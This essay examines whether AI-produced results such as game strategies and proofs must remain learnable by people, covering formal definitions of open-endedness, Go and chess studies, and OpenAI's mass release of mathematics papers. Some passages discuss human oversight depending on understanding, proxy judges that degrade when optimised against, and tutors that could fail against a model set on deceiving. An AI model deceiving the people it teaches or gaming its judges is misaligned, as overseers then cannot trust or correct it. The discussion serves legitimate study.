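# Whether AI results must stay learnable by people once AI outpaces human understanding

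## What it means to require that people can learn from an AI's results

The learnability requirement is that studying what an AI system has already produced should help people understand what it produces next. It covers any output that people can study, which researchers call an artifact, such as a game strategy, a mathematical proof or a computer program. The requirement comes from research on open-ended AI, meaning systems that are meant to keep producing new things instead of finishing one fixed task.

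People can already confirm some AI results before they understand them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that such a check can establish that a proof is correct without any human understanding it. Anyone who holds to the learnability requirement has to say what should happen to a result that has been confirmed but that people don't yet understand.

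### Novelty and learnability as predictions

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalized the requirement in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define a system as open-ended if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Both properties depend on the observer.

Suppose a system produces artifacts one after another. An observer who has seen them up to number $t$ builds a model of what the system does and uses it to predict a later artifact, number $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly that prediction misses, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over any randomness in the system. The system is novel to this observer if

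$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that an observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. Hughes and colleagues credit the researcher Lisa Soros with the informal version, that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

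The main example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new, but it cannot grasp the principles behind any of them. The designs surprise a student of aerospace engineering, who learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast aerospace knowledge understands each design and finds nothing new in it.

Noise also fails. A television that shows pure static stops being novel once the viewer has learned that every picture is random. If a remote control keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each switch surprises the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so there is nothing to learn.

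One useful example is a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. New articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier articles help with later ones because human knowledge is connected. This continues until the reader's memory is full. For example, if article 1 defines a derivative and articles 5 to 7 rely on that definition, a hypothetical reader who can remember only three articles at a time may have forgotten it by then.

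| Articles read so far | Loss on article 5 | Loss on article 6 | Loss on article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The loss rises along each row, which satisfies novelty, provided that the articles after the seventh continue the pattern. Learnability requires the loss to decrease down each column, and at first the loss on article 5 does, from 8 to 6 to 4. Then the reader finishes the fourth article and forgets the first, which defined the derivative, and the loss on article 5 rises to 5. That single rise breaks learnability, even though the reader still predicts article 5 better than after reading one article. Hughes and colleagues admit that this condition is strict and suggest a looser one, in which a longer history may fail to help with some small probability. The looser condition allows for an occasional unlucky reading, but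 not for a reader who reliably forgets.

These formulas account for results that are too complex for people to understand, but not for results that come too fast for people to study. They assume that the observer at step $t$ has studied everything up to $t$, however long that took. They therefore don't represent a person who could understand every artifact but has had time to study only a tenth of them.

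The formulas also leave out understanding, because they measure prediction. A bank clerk who has watched a model decide a thousand loan applications may predict the next decision well without knowing why the model makes it. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, want people to be able to explain and contest claims as well as predict. Hughes and colleagues propose to measure open-endedness for humans by how well people predict a system. An experimenter can carry that out, but it is probably too easy a test of understanding.

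Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the definition. *ROTATE* (2025), which concerns training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, restates both conditions and applies them to its own training system. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise the sharpest objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable strategies without acquiring anything that improves its performance. Their own definition uses the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this amount growing in proportion to time. This definition doesn't involve an outside observer. Endless progress can therefore be defined without mentioning people, and anyone who wants people to keep learning has to argue for that separately.

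### From a definition to a norm

If learnability is only a definition, it doesn't restrict what an AI system can do. Once a system's artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system no longer counts as open-ended for people, but it can keep running. Hughes and colleagues note that an artificial superhuman intelligence, with more memory than a person, may still judge itself open-ended after humans no longer do.

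The same paper also defends a norm that rules out some systems: any open-ended system that people would want to build "should have the ability to bring human observers along with it". It argues that people can oversee and steer a system only if they understand at least part of what its new artifacts signify. This gets harder as the artifacts grow more complex, and eventually people can no longer give informed guidance. The system may then be unsafe, and it is also less useful because people can no longer learn from it. The paper proposes two ways to meet the norm. One is interpretability research, which tries to explain how a system works on the inside. The other is to prefer systems that explain themselves, or whose goal is to teach the people who observe them.

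The argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that oversight requires understanding. If people could oversee a system by running each artifact through a reliable checker, much of the argument would fail. How far this works depends on the artifact. A proof checker can settle whether a formal statement follows from its axioms, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement captures the intended theorem and whether the theorem matters. For a new drug, the nearest equivalent is a clinical trial, which is slower and less certain. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a perspective on AI in physics, agrees with Hughes and colleagues that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise and to prove wrong, and that their limits are harder to find. That seems right for physics, but less obviously right for a theorem with a machine-checked proof.

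Heidari and Mohseni give the norm further support that does not depend on safety. They assume that AI is better than human researchers at the core tasks of science, and ask why people should still understand the results. Part of their answer is again about safety, because understanding lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems it relies on. But they also hold that understanding is valuable in itself, and that a society which cannot understand what it acts on cannot really decide its own course. They concede that the safety reason would weigh less if people could verify that AI systems reliably pursue human aims, though the other reasons would be unaffected. If oversight were the only reason for the norm, the norm could lapse once oversight tools improved.

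### Whose learning counts

Whether an AI's results are learnable depends on which "human observers" are meant. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman Go program stops being learnable to an average player at some stage of its training, while experts may still be learning from it. If the average person must be able to learn from a result, much of present-day physics fails the requirement even with no AI involved. If it is enough for a single leading expert to learn from it, the requirement may depend on that one person's word.

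A community is the more promising candidate. Heidari and Mohseni ask for understanding that many people share between them, so that no one has to grasp everything. For this to mean anything, someone must understand each part, and the community must pass its abilities on to new members. Hughes and colleagues make the related point that human technology stays open-ended for humans because people can compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold. This kind of work is called digestion, and it involves explaining a result, connecting it to what the community already knows and making it usable. A result that takes a specialist a year to follow may take a student a week once someone has digested it.

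The formal definition allows any observer, including a person helped by AI. Hughes and colleagues explicitly include companies, governments and AI systems, although they put humans first where safety is concerned. Heidari and Mohseni are stricter. They do not count an AI system's own understanding towards human understanding, however good it is, if people cannot acquire it. They accept people learning from an AI, but researchers must then be able to answer for the work without it, for example in an examination or in reply to a reviewer. Someone who learned a proof from a chatbot passes this test if they can now defend it themselves, but not if they have to relay each question to the chatbot.

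Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that the choice of observer will not matter in the end. If every reasonable observer eventually predicts roughly as Solomonoff induction does, an idealised method that weighs all computable explanations by their simplicity, then all of them will eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. But Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation, which people do not have.

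*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much what can be learned from data depends on the observer. Its simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. An observer with the key can predict every digit, but one without it, and with realistic computing time, cannot tell a good generator's output from pure noise. The paper defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It estimates epiplexity from how neural networks learn, so this is not yet a measure for people. Still, an advanced system's results could similarly look almost like noise to every human reader, even if another machine could find a lot of structure in them.

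### Models that stand in for people

Asking people to judge results is slow, so builders of open-ended systems often use a model instead. Hughes and colleagues call this model a proxy observer. It is part of the system and guides it towards artifacts that the real observer, outside the system, would find novel and learnable.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built an early example in *OMNI*. They trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They started with 15 tasks they considered interesting, then added 90 dull variants, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They used a statistical measure to pick out tasks on which the agent was making progress. They then used GPT-3, a language model of the time, to pick out tasks a person would find interesting, and the agent practised the others far less. The agent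 learned 82 tasks with both filters, 55 with the progress measure alone, and 4 with random practice.

This clearly works as a way to train agents. But "interesting" here means interesting to people, in a language model's estimate, and "learnable" means learnable by the agent, so no person has to learn anything. That would be a serious gap in a system that claimed to keep people informed. Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to go wrong once a system optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and suggest correcting the judge with fresh human feedback.

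Even without that pressure, automatic judgments sometimes differ from people's. A follow-up paper, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), had a language model write code to decide whether a simulated robot had completed its task. Fifty people were asked the same question, and their answers agreed with the code's 72.7% of the time. Judging whether a robot has crossed a bridge is easier than judging whether a mathematician would understand a proof.

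### What can happen when results outrun people

If a laboratory or journal adopts the norm and the results keep coming, the outcome depends partly on uptake, the rate at which people come to understand new results well enough to explain and use them.

If people could understand the results but need time, the requirement limits how quickly the results can be used. Suppose a system proposes fifty new materials a week, but a manufacturer uses only those its chemists can explain. If the chemists manage two a week, the manufacturer uses two. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* includes a caveat to its own case that attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress". Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that people die when research on a disease is slowed, and they grant that their replies do not remove this harm altogether.

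If some results are beyond people however long they study, requiring that results be learnable would permanently rule those results out. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the prospect of AI models that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy and that no human mind can truly comprehend. A journal that published only theories its readers could learn would never publish such a model. Whether people face such a limit is disputed, and the physicist David Deutsch, for one, denies it.

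A pretext is harder to spot because the requirement appears to have been met. Authors may tick the journal's box declaring that they understand the result their AI system found, without having followed the argument. A company may say it is holding back a discovery until people can absorb it, when it wants a head start on competitors. Using proxy observers invites the same abuse, since getting a model to judge that people could learn from a result takes much less effort than teaching them. Heidari and Mohseni try to address this by relying on claims that others can test. A colleague can expose a false claim of understanding by asking a few questions, whereas nobody can see whether an author thought before asking an AI.

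People who expect these outcomes can respond in three broad ways. The first, pacing, means producing or releasing results only as fast as people can absorb them. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) fear that new artifacts will arrive faster than society can interpret and govern them. Among other remedies, they propose a complexity or novelty budget, which would limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before. For instance, a system that designs engines might change only one component per version so that engineers can follow. Pacing deliberately lets the speed of human learning limit progress, and it doesn't help with results that are beyond human understanding.

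AI tutors address the other side of the problem by helping people learn more. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to keep track of what a person knows and teach accordingly, so that people do not keep falling further behind. They imagine a chess tutor that finds out what a player already understands and sets puzzles just beyond it, until the player has learned an idea that no human had taught before. If this works, people will learn more of what AI discovers, and the limit on what they can understand may rise too. The approach relies on the tutor being honest, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool for a model that sets out to deceive.

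The remaining response is to accept results that have been reliably verified even though nobody can explain why they are correct. Medicine has long done this. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would allow the same for AI results, on conditions. Researchers must state whether any human can explain why a result holds, and they must disclose when an argument relies on an unexplained finding, so that later readers do not assume the finding is understood. They then work first on explaining the results whose failure would have the worst consequences. This suspends the learnability requirement for a given result without abandoning it, as long as someone eventually explains the result. If AI output grows faster than people can learn from it, the share of scientific knowledge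 that people understand will shrink, and Heidari and Mohseni leave it to each field to decide how large a gap it will accept.

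## Go and chess: superhuman play that experts could still learn from

Go and chess provide the best evidence that people can keep learning from a system after it has surpassed them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Superhuman Go programs became freely available in 2017, and professionals have trained with them since. Records of professional games go back decades, so researchers can compare how people played before and after the programs became available.

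### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged the moves with KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. In each position KataGo picked its own best move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the professional had actually made. The gap between the two gives the professional's score:

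$$\text{decision quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human's move})$$

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research had found that people learned from AI mainly in that part. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If the first new sequence appears at move 10, the game scores 50. If it appears at move 25, the game scores 35.

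Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty also rose, even though it tends to fall over time because each recorded game makes it harder to play something new early on. Shin and colleagues compared the first move in each game that departed from earlier recorded games with all the other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table shows average quality in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

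| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players' new moves were usually worse than their other moves, but afterwards they were almost as good. The gain per move is small, but it adds up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement after the first public release of a superhuman Go program. They studied 750,990 moves from 25,033 games by 1,242 professionals, which is exactly 30 moves per game, so their result also concerns only a small part of each game.

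### Understanding or memory

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals did not improve simply by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game. Replies to opponents' moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. If professionals had been copying whole sequences from such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty barely changed.

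tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, objects that these tests misunderstand how Go players memorise. The blogger, who plays competitively, explains that players don't learn whole boards by heart. They learn local sequences for a corner or a side, and early in a game the corners barely affect one another. One of the blogger's own practice games left an online database of 80,000 games at move 7. By move 36, neither player had yet made a move that they hadn't memorised for that part of the board. Early positions also offer many moves of nearly equal value, and players know which of these the programs like. A professional can therefore reach a new position, or play something other than KataGo's favourite, and still be working from memory.

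This is convincing as a criticism of the tests. It applies even with the AI games added, because a player who combines memorised corners in a new arrangement produces a whole-board sequence found in no program's game. Players presumably still need some judgement to decide which sequence to start, but the data can't show how much of their improved opening play they understand.

The blogger also points out that earlier research found no improvement after move 60, in games that usually last about 240 moves. Most of the decisive choices come after that point, when the local fights merge and memorization helps little. If professionals had understood the reasons behind the programs' openings, one might expect at least some of that understanding to improve their later play.

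There is some evidence that play also changed later in the game, though in a different way. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions shifted together. Their measure, which they call tension, is high when one move could affect several fights at once. They added up the tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level.

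Nobody can memorise the middle of a Go game, so this suggests that professionals picked up something more general, a willingness to leave several fights unresolved. High tension doesn't show that they play those positions well, since beginners also create it by fighting everywhere, and random moves create even more. Cerioli and colleagues use other measures to separate these from modern professional play. They found that in balanced positions human errors rise steadily through the late middlegame, while the errors of a mixed group of AI programs seem to stay low. Tension began rising eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so superhuman AI can't have caused all of the increase.

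Research that Cerioli and colleagues cite found that professional Go openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, and that play converged on fewer patterns. Professionals apparently needed about three years to absorb the main shift. They may have stopped there because they had learned all they could, or because there was little more to learn from the openings.

People did not catch up with Go AI. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, each with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. He lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. This was an achievement, because KataGo had previously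 beaten professionals heavily at the same handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), another Chinese report. But Shin won by keeping the games simple. He opened the second with a long standard sequence that used up much of the open space, and he avoided fights in the third. He had learned how to protect a lead against a stronger opponent, but he was still far from playing as KataGo does.

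Professional Go players are fairly open about copying AI moves. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes them training daily with KataGo and repeating its moves instead of developing their own style. In a magazine feature quoted in *Article*, a forum post by towforce (2026), the journalist Michelle Kim reported that even top players don't understand all of these moves. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, told Kim that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

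### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go studies cover what players picked up on their own. In chess, researchers have tried to extract ideas from a program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, and teach them to players. AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that it still developed internal counterparts to many human chess concepts. That overlap probably makes the rest of its knowledge easier for people to understand.

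A chess program's concepts may overlap least with human ones in the parts of its network that matter most to its play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

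Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treat a concept as a set of weights, which they apply to those numbers to score how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the list of numbers for the position $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the list for the same point in a rejected line. The researchers look for a non-zero set of weights $v$, with as few weights in use as possible, such that

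$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. In words, the concept must be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one, all the way along.

In a made-up case, each position has only three numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 4, 0). The first number is the same in both lines, and the third is lower in the preferred line at one step and higher at the next. Only the second number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so putting all the weight on it captures what might be the idea behind the plan. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the relevant number would be lower in the preferred line at both steps.

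The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, since those were more likely to be complex. They therefore used positions from its games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on two layers where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than positions from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent ways and the grandmasters' in 7,857.

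This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. Some only made sense in a single position, and others were ideas people already had. Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn each concept. For each one, they collected more positions that seemed to involve it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

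The next filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

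A network stood in for a person in deciding which concepts counted as learnable, so Hughes and colleagues would call it a proxy observer. The grandmasters then provided the check that such proxies usually lack. But they saw only the concepts the network had passed, so the experiment can't show whether AlphaZero also has good concepts that no person could learn.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

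| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, even though they were already among the best in the world and had only a handful of examples to learn from. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

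In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, where Black would want to push a pawn to drive it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakens the cover around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn push, White would be losing. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster found this combination useful and "not natural". After studying the concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

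The test counts a move as correct if AlphaZero would play it, so it measures how well people predict the program. This is close to the formal definition of learnability, and by that standard the grandmasters learned. It is less clear whether they understood. They could explain the purpose of individual moves, and one said that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. But Schut and colleagues concede that their descriptions may miss the depth of these concepts, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. A grandmaster may therefore learn to find such moves even though nobody can state the idea behind them. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to be able to explain and defend what they have learned, would probably consider this only a partial success.

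The experiment is also very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because top players look for unobvious moves anyway. The experiment had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, which could have settled the question. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results varied so much between concepts that an ordinary standard error across the 13 of them can't be below about 0.3. The gain probably still isn't chance, but its exact size is unreliable. On the other hand, the grandmasters might have learned more if they'd had more time and been able to play their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was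 wrong with them.

### Why games are an easy case

Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from AlphaGo largely because people invented Go. The rules fit on a page, every player knows what counts as winning, and AlphaGo can only place stones. This helps, but it can't fully explain why people can learn from AlphaGo. Mathematicians also choose their own definitions and axioms, and simple rules can still lead to strategies that nobody can follow.

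Fast feedback probably matters more. A professional who doubts a move can try an alternative, and KataGo will show within seconds how good it is and how the opponent should reply. The player can do this thousands of times a year. Shin and colleagues' study and Schut and colleagues' experiment also relied on this feedback, using a program to supply the scores. A chemist who wants to know why an AI system prefers one catalyst to another may wait weeks for each answer, and many fields have no trusted way to judge the answer.

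The players also had time to learn. Schut and colleagues studied a finished AlphaZero that stayed the same while the grandmasters worked on it. Go programs kept getting stronger after 2017, but the game didn't change, and players could study one version for as long as they liked. Even so, the main change in professional Go took about three years. Neither study tested what would happen if a system produced a shift of that size every few months, but professionals would fall further behind each time, even if they could eventually have learned every new idea.

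The studies also did not test ordinary players. Hughes and colleagues argue, but did not show experimentally, that average players stop learning from a Go program before experts do. Their claim fits the choice of participants by Schut and colleagues, who suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts from examples alone, and that other people might need a different kind of teaching.

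People with access to a superhuman program can also seem to have learned from it when they have not. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made it possible. The blogger looked through the games and concluded that the acquaintance had used a program to cheat in every one. The blogger thinks players who cheat like this often believe they are still making their own decisions. The blogger does know people who clearly improved by studying with AI, and is still trying to work out what they do differently.

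However, researchers used an automated search to find strategies that beat programs built on AlphaZero's design, and Hughes and colleagues note that some were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A superhuman player can therefore have weaknesses that amateurs can understand, even if they don't understand the rest of its play.

Most players learn what a program has discovered from other people. Analysts worked through AlphaZero's games by hand and explained some of its recurring ideas in a book, *Game Changer*, which a club player can read even if they couldn't learn from the raw games. AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters what it would play, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that some newer models can give reasons for their moves in English. Programs may therefore take over part of the analysts' work.

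## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers: results faster than readers

Professional Go players took about three years to absorb one large change in how people play. On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model. Five weeks later, mathematicians still hadn't worked systematically through even the papers that came with Lean code.

### What OpenAI released

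Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the totals as 722 papers on 372 problems, since one problem can have several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers. One group contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about problems for which even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Other papers in the group directly prove some of the conjecture's best-known consequences. The groups' labels run to at least 376, so the last label is slightly higher than the total number of problems.

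OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it fully solved 63% of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Reading a paper can take longer than producing its result. One paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, is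 62 pages long. At ten minutes a page, which would be fast for research mathematics, a specialist would need more than ten hours to read it once.

The October release followed two smaller announcements. In August, OpenAI shared ten results that cost about $2,000 in total to find, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A newer model, whose training began on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. These figures don't give a reliable growth rate, because they come from different models and OpenAI chose what to announce and when. But the company evidently had more results than it knew how to publish, and it consulted AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians, about how to release them.

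### How much people have checked and explained

Counts of the papers with Lean code vary, partly because some people count papers and others count problems. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, or about 156, on 10 October. DeMillo and Lipton give 162 machine-verified papers in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), but they are probably counting problems too, since 162 is 44% of the problems and only 22% of the papers. By 12 November, 290 results had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean. For about 38 of those results, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, because OpenAI published some of the code before it was complete.

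The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction from it. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Seventeen of 722 papers is a small share, but it reflects only the errors found in four days. DeMillo and Lipton argue that the withdrawals show that the whole automated process is fragile. However, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so their withdrawal is no reason to doubt the papers that do.

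Twelve days after the release, the computer scientist William Gasarch wrote that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) expects people to understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but says of each step that it "will take time". OpenAI has partly conceded the point: it promised better explanations in future releases and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

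Some papers quickly received attention. One is a 199-page step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it is probably the longest-awaited result in the release. Leech and colleagues report that somebody outside OpenAI repeated its Lean check, the mathematician Frank Calegari assessed its significance, and other researchers have built on it. But this was among the most famous problems in the release. On 12 November, Xena noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean code proves what the paper says, though the post gives no reason to expect failures. People can confirm this without understanding the proof, so explanation has presumably progressed even less.

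### From a proof to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains why correct proofs alone aren't yet progress. He starts from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and finds that he has to keep adding to it. Many supposed solutions are wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may still baffle everyone, so it needs a clear explanation. Even a clear paper achieves little until other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas. Finally, the result has to enter the standard theory of its field, where people restate it in its most natural form, replace the first proof with a better one and teach it to students.

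| Stage | What people need | How far AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proof | Greatly |
| Verification | Confidence that the proof is correct | Greatly, especially when AI can write the proof in Lean |
| Exposition | A clear explanation | Somewhat, and probably more in future |
| Acceptance | Experts who referee the result, value it and use it | Little, though AI could filter out poor submissions |
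| Absorption into standard theory | A settled version for textbooks and teaching | Least of all |

Tao describes the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He expects proofs to pile up waiting for verification, then for a readable version, then for referees, and finally for a place in the standard theory. Speeding up one stage therefore mostly moves the backlog to the next. If a computer verified all 722 papers, mathematicians would know the results were right but would still have to read the papers.

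This had begun before October. When Tao wrote his essay in August, a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

When proofs were scarce, the number of solved problems was a fairly good measure of progress. A person who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique along the way, taught it to students and attracted colleagues who extended it. An AI system can now provide the solution without the new technique, the teaching or the colleagues. In his October slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) therefore argues that solving problems for its own sake has become a misleading goal. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved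 and that new ones will always appear, so AI systems are unlikely to run out of problems.

Tao thinks a paper can be too smoothly written, which complicates using AI for exposition, the stage where it looks able to help most. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation, and readers learn from these where to slow down. If a proof has twenty steps, nineteen of them routine, and an AI system explains each in four equally clear lines, a student can agree with all twenty and never notice which one contained the new idea. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He says struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

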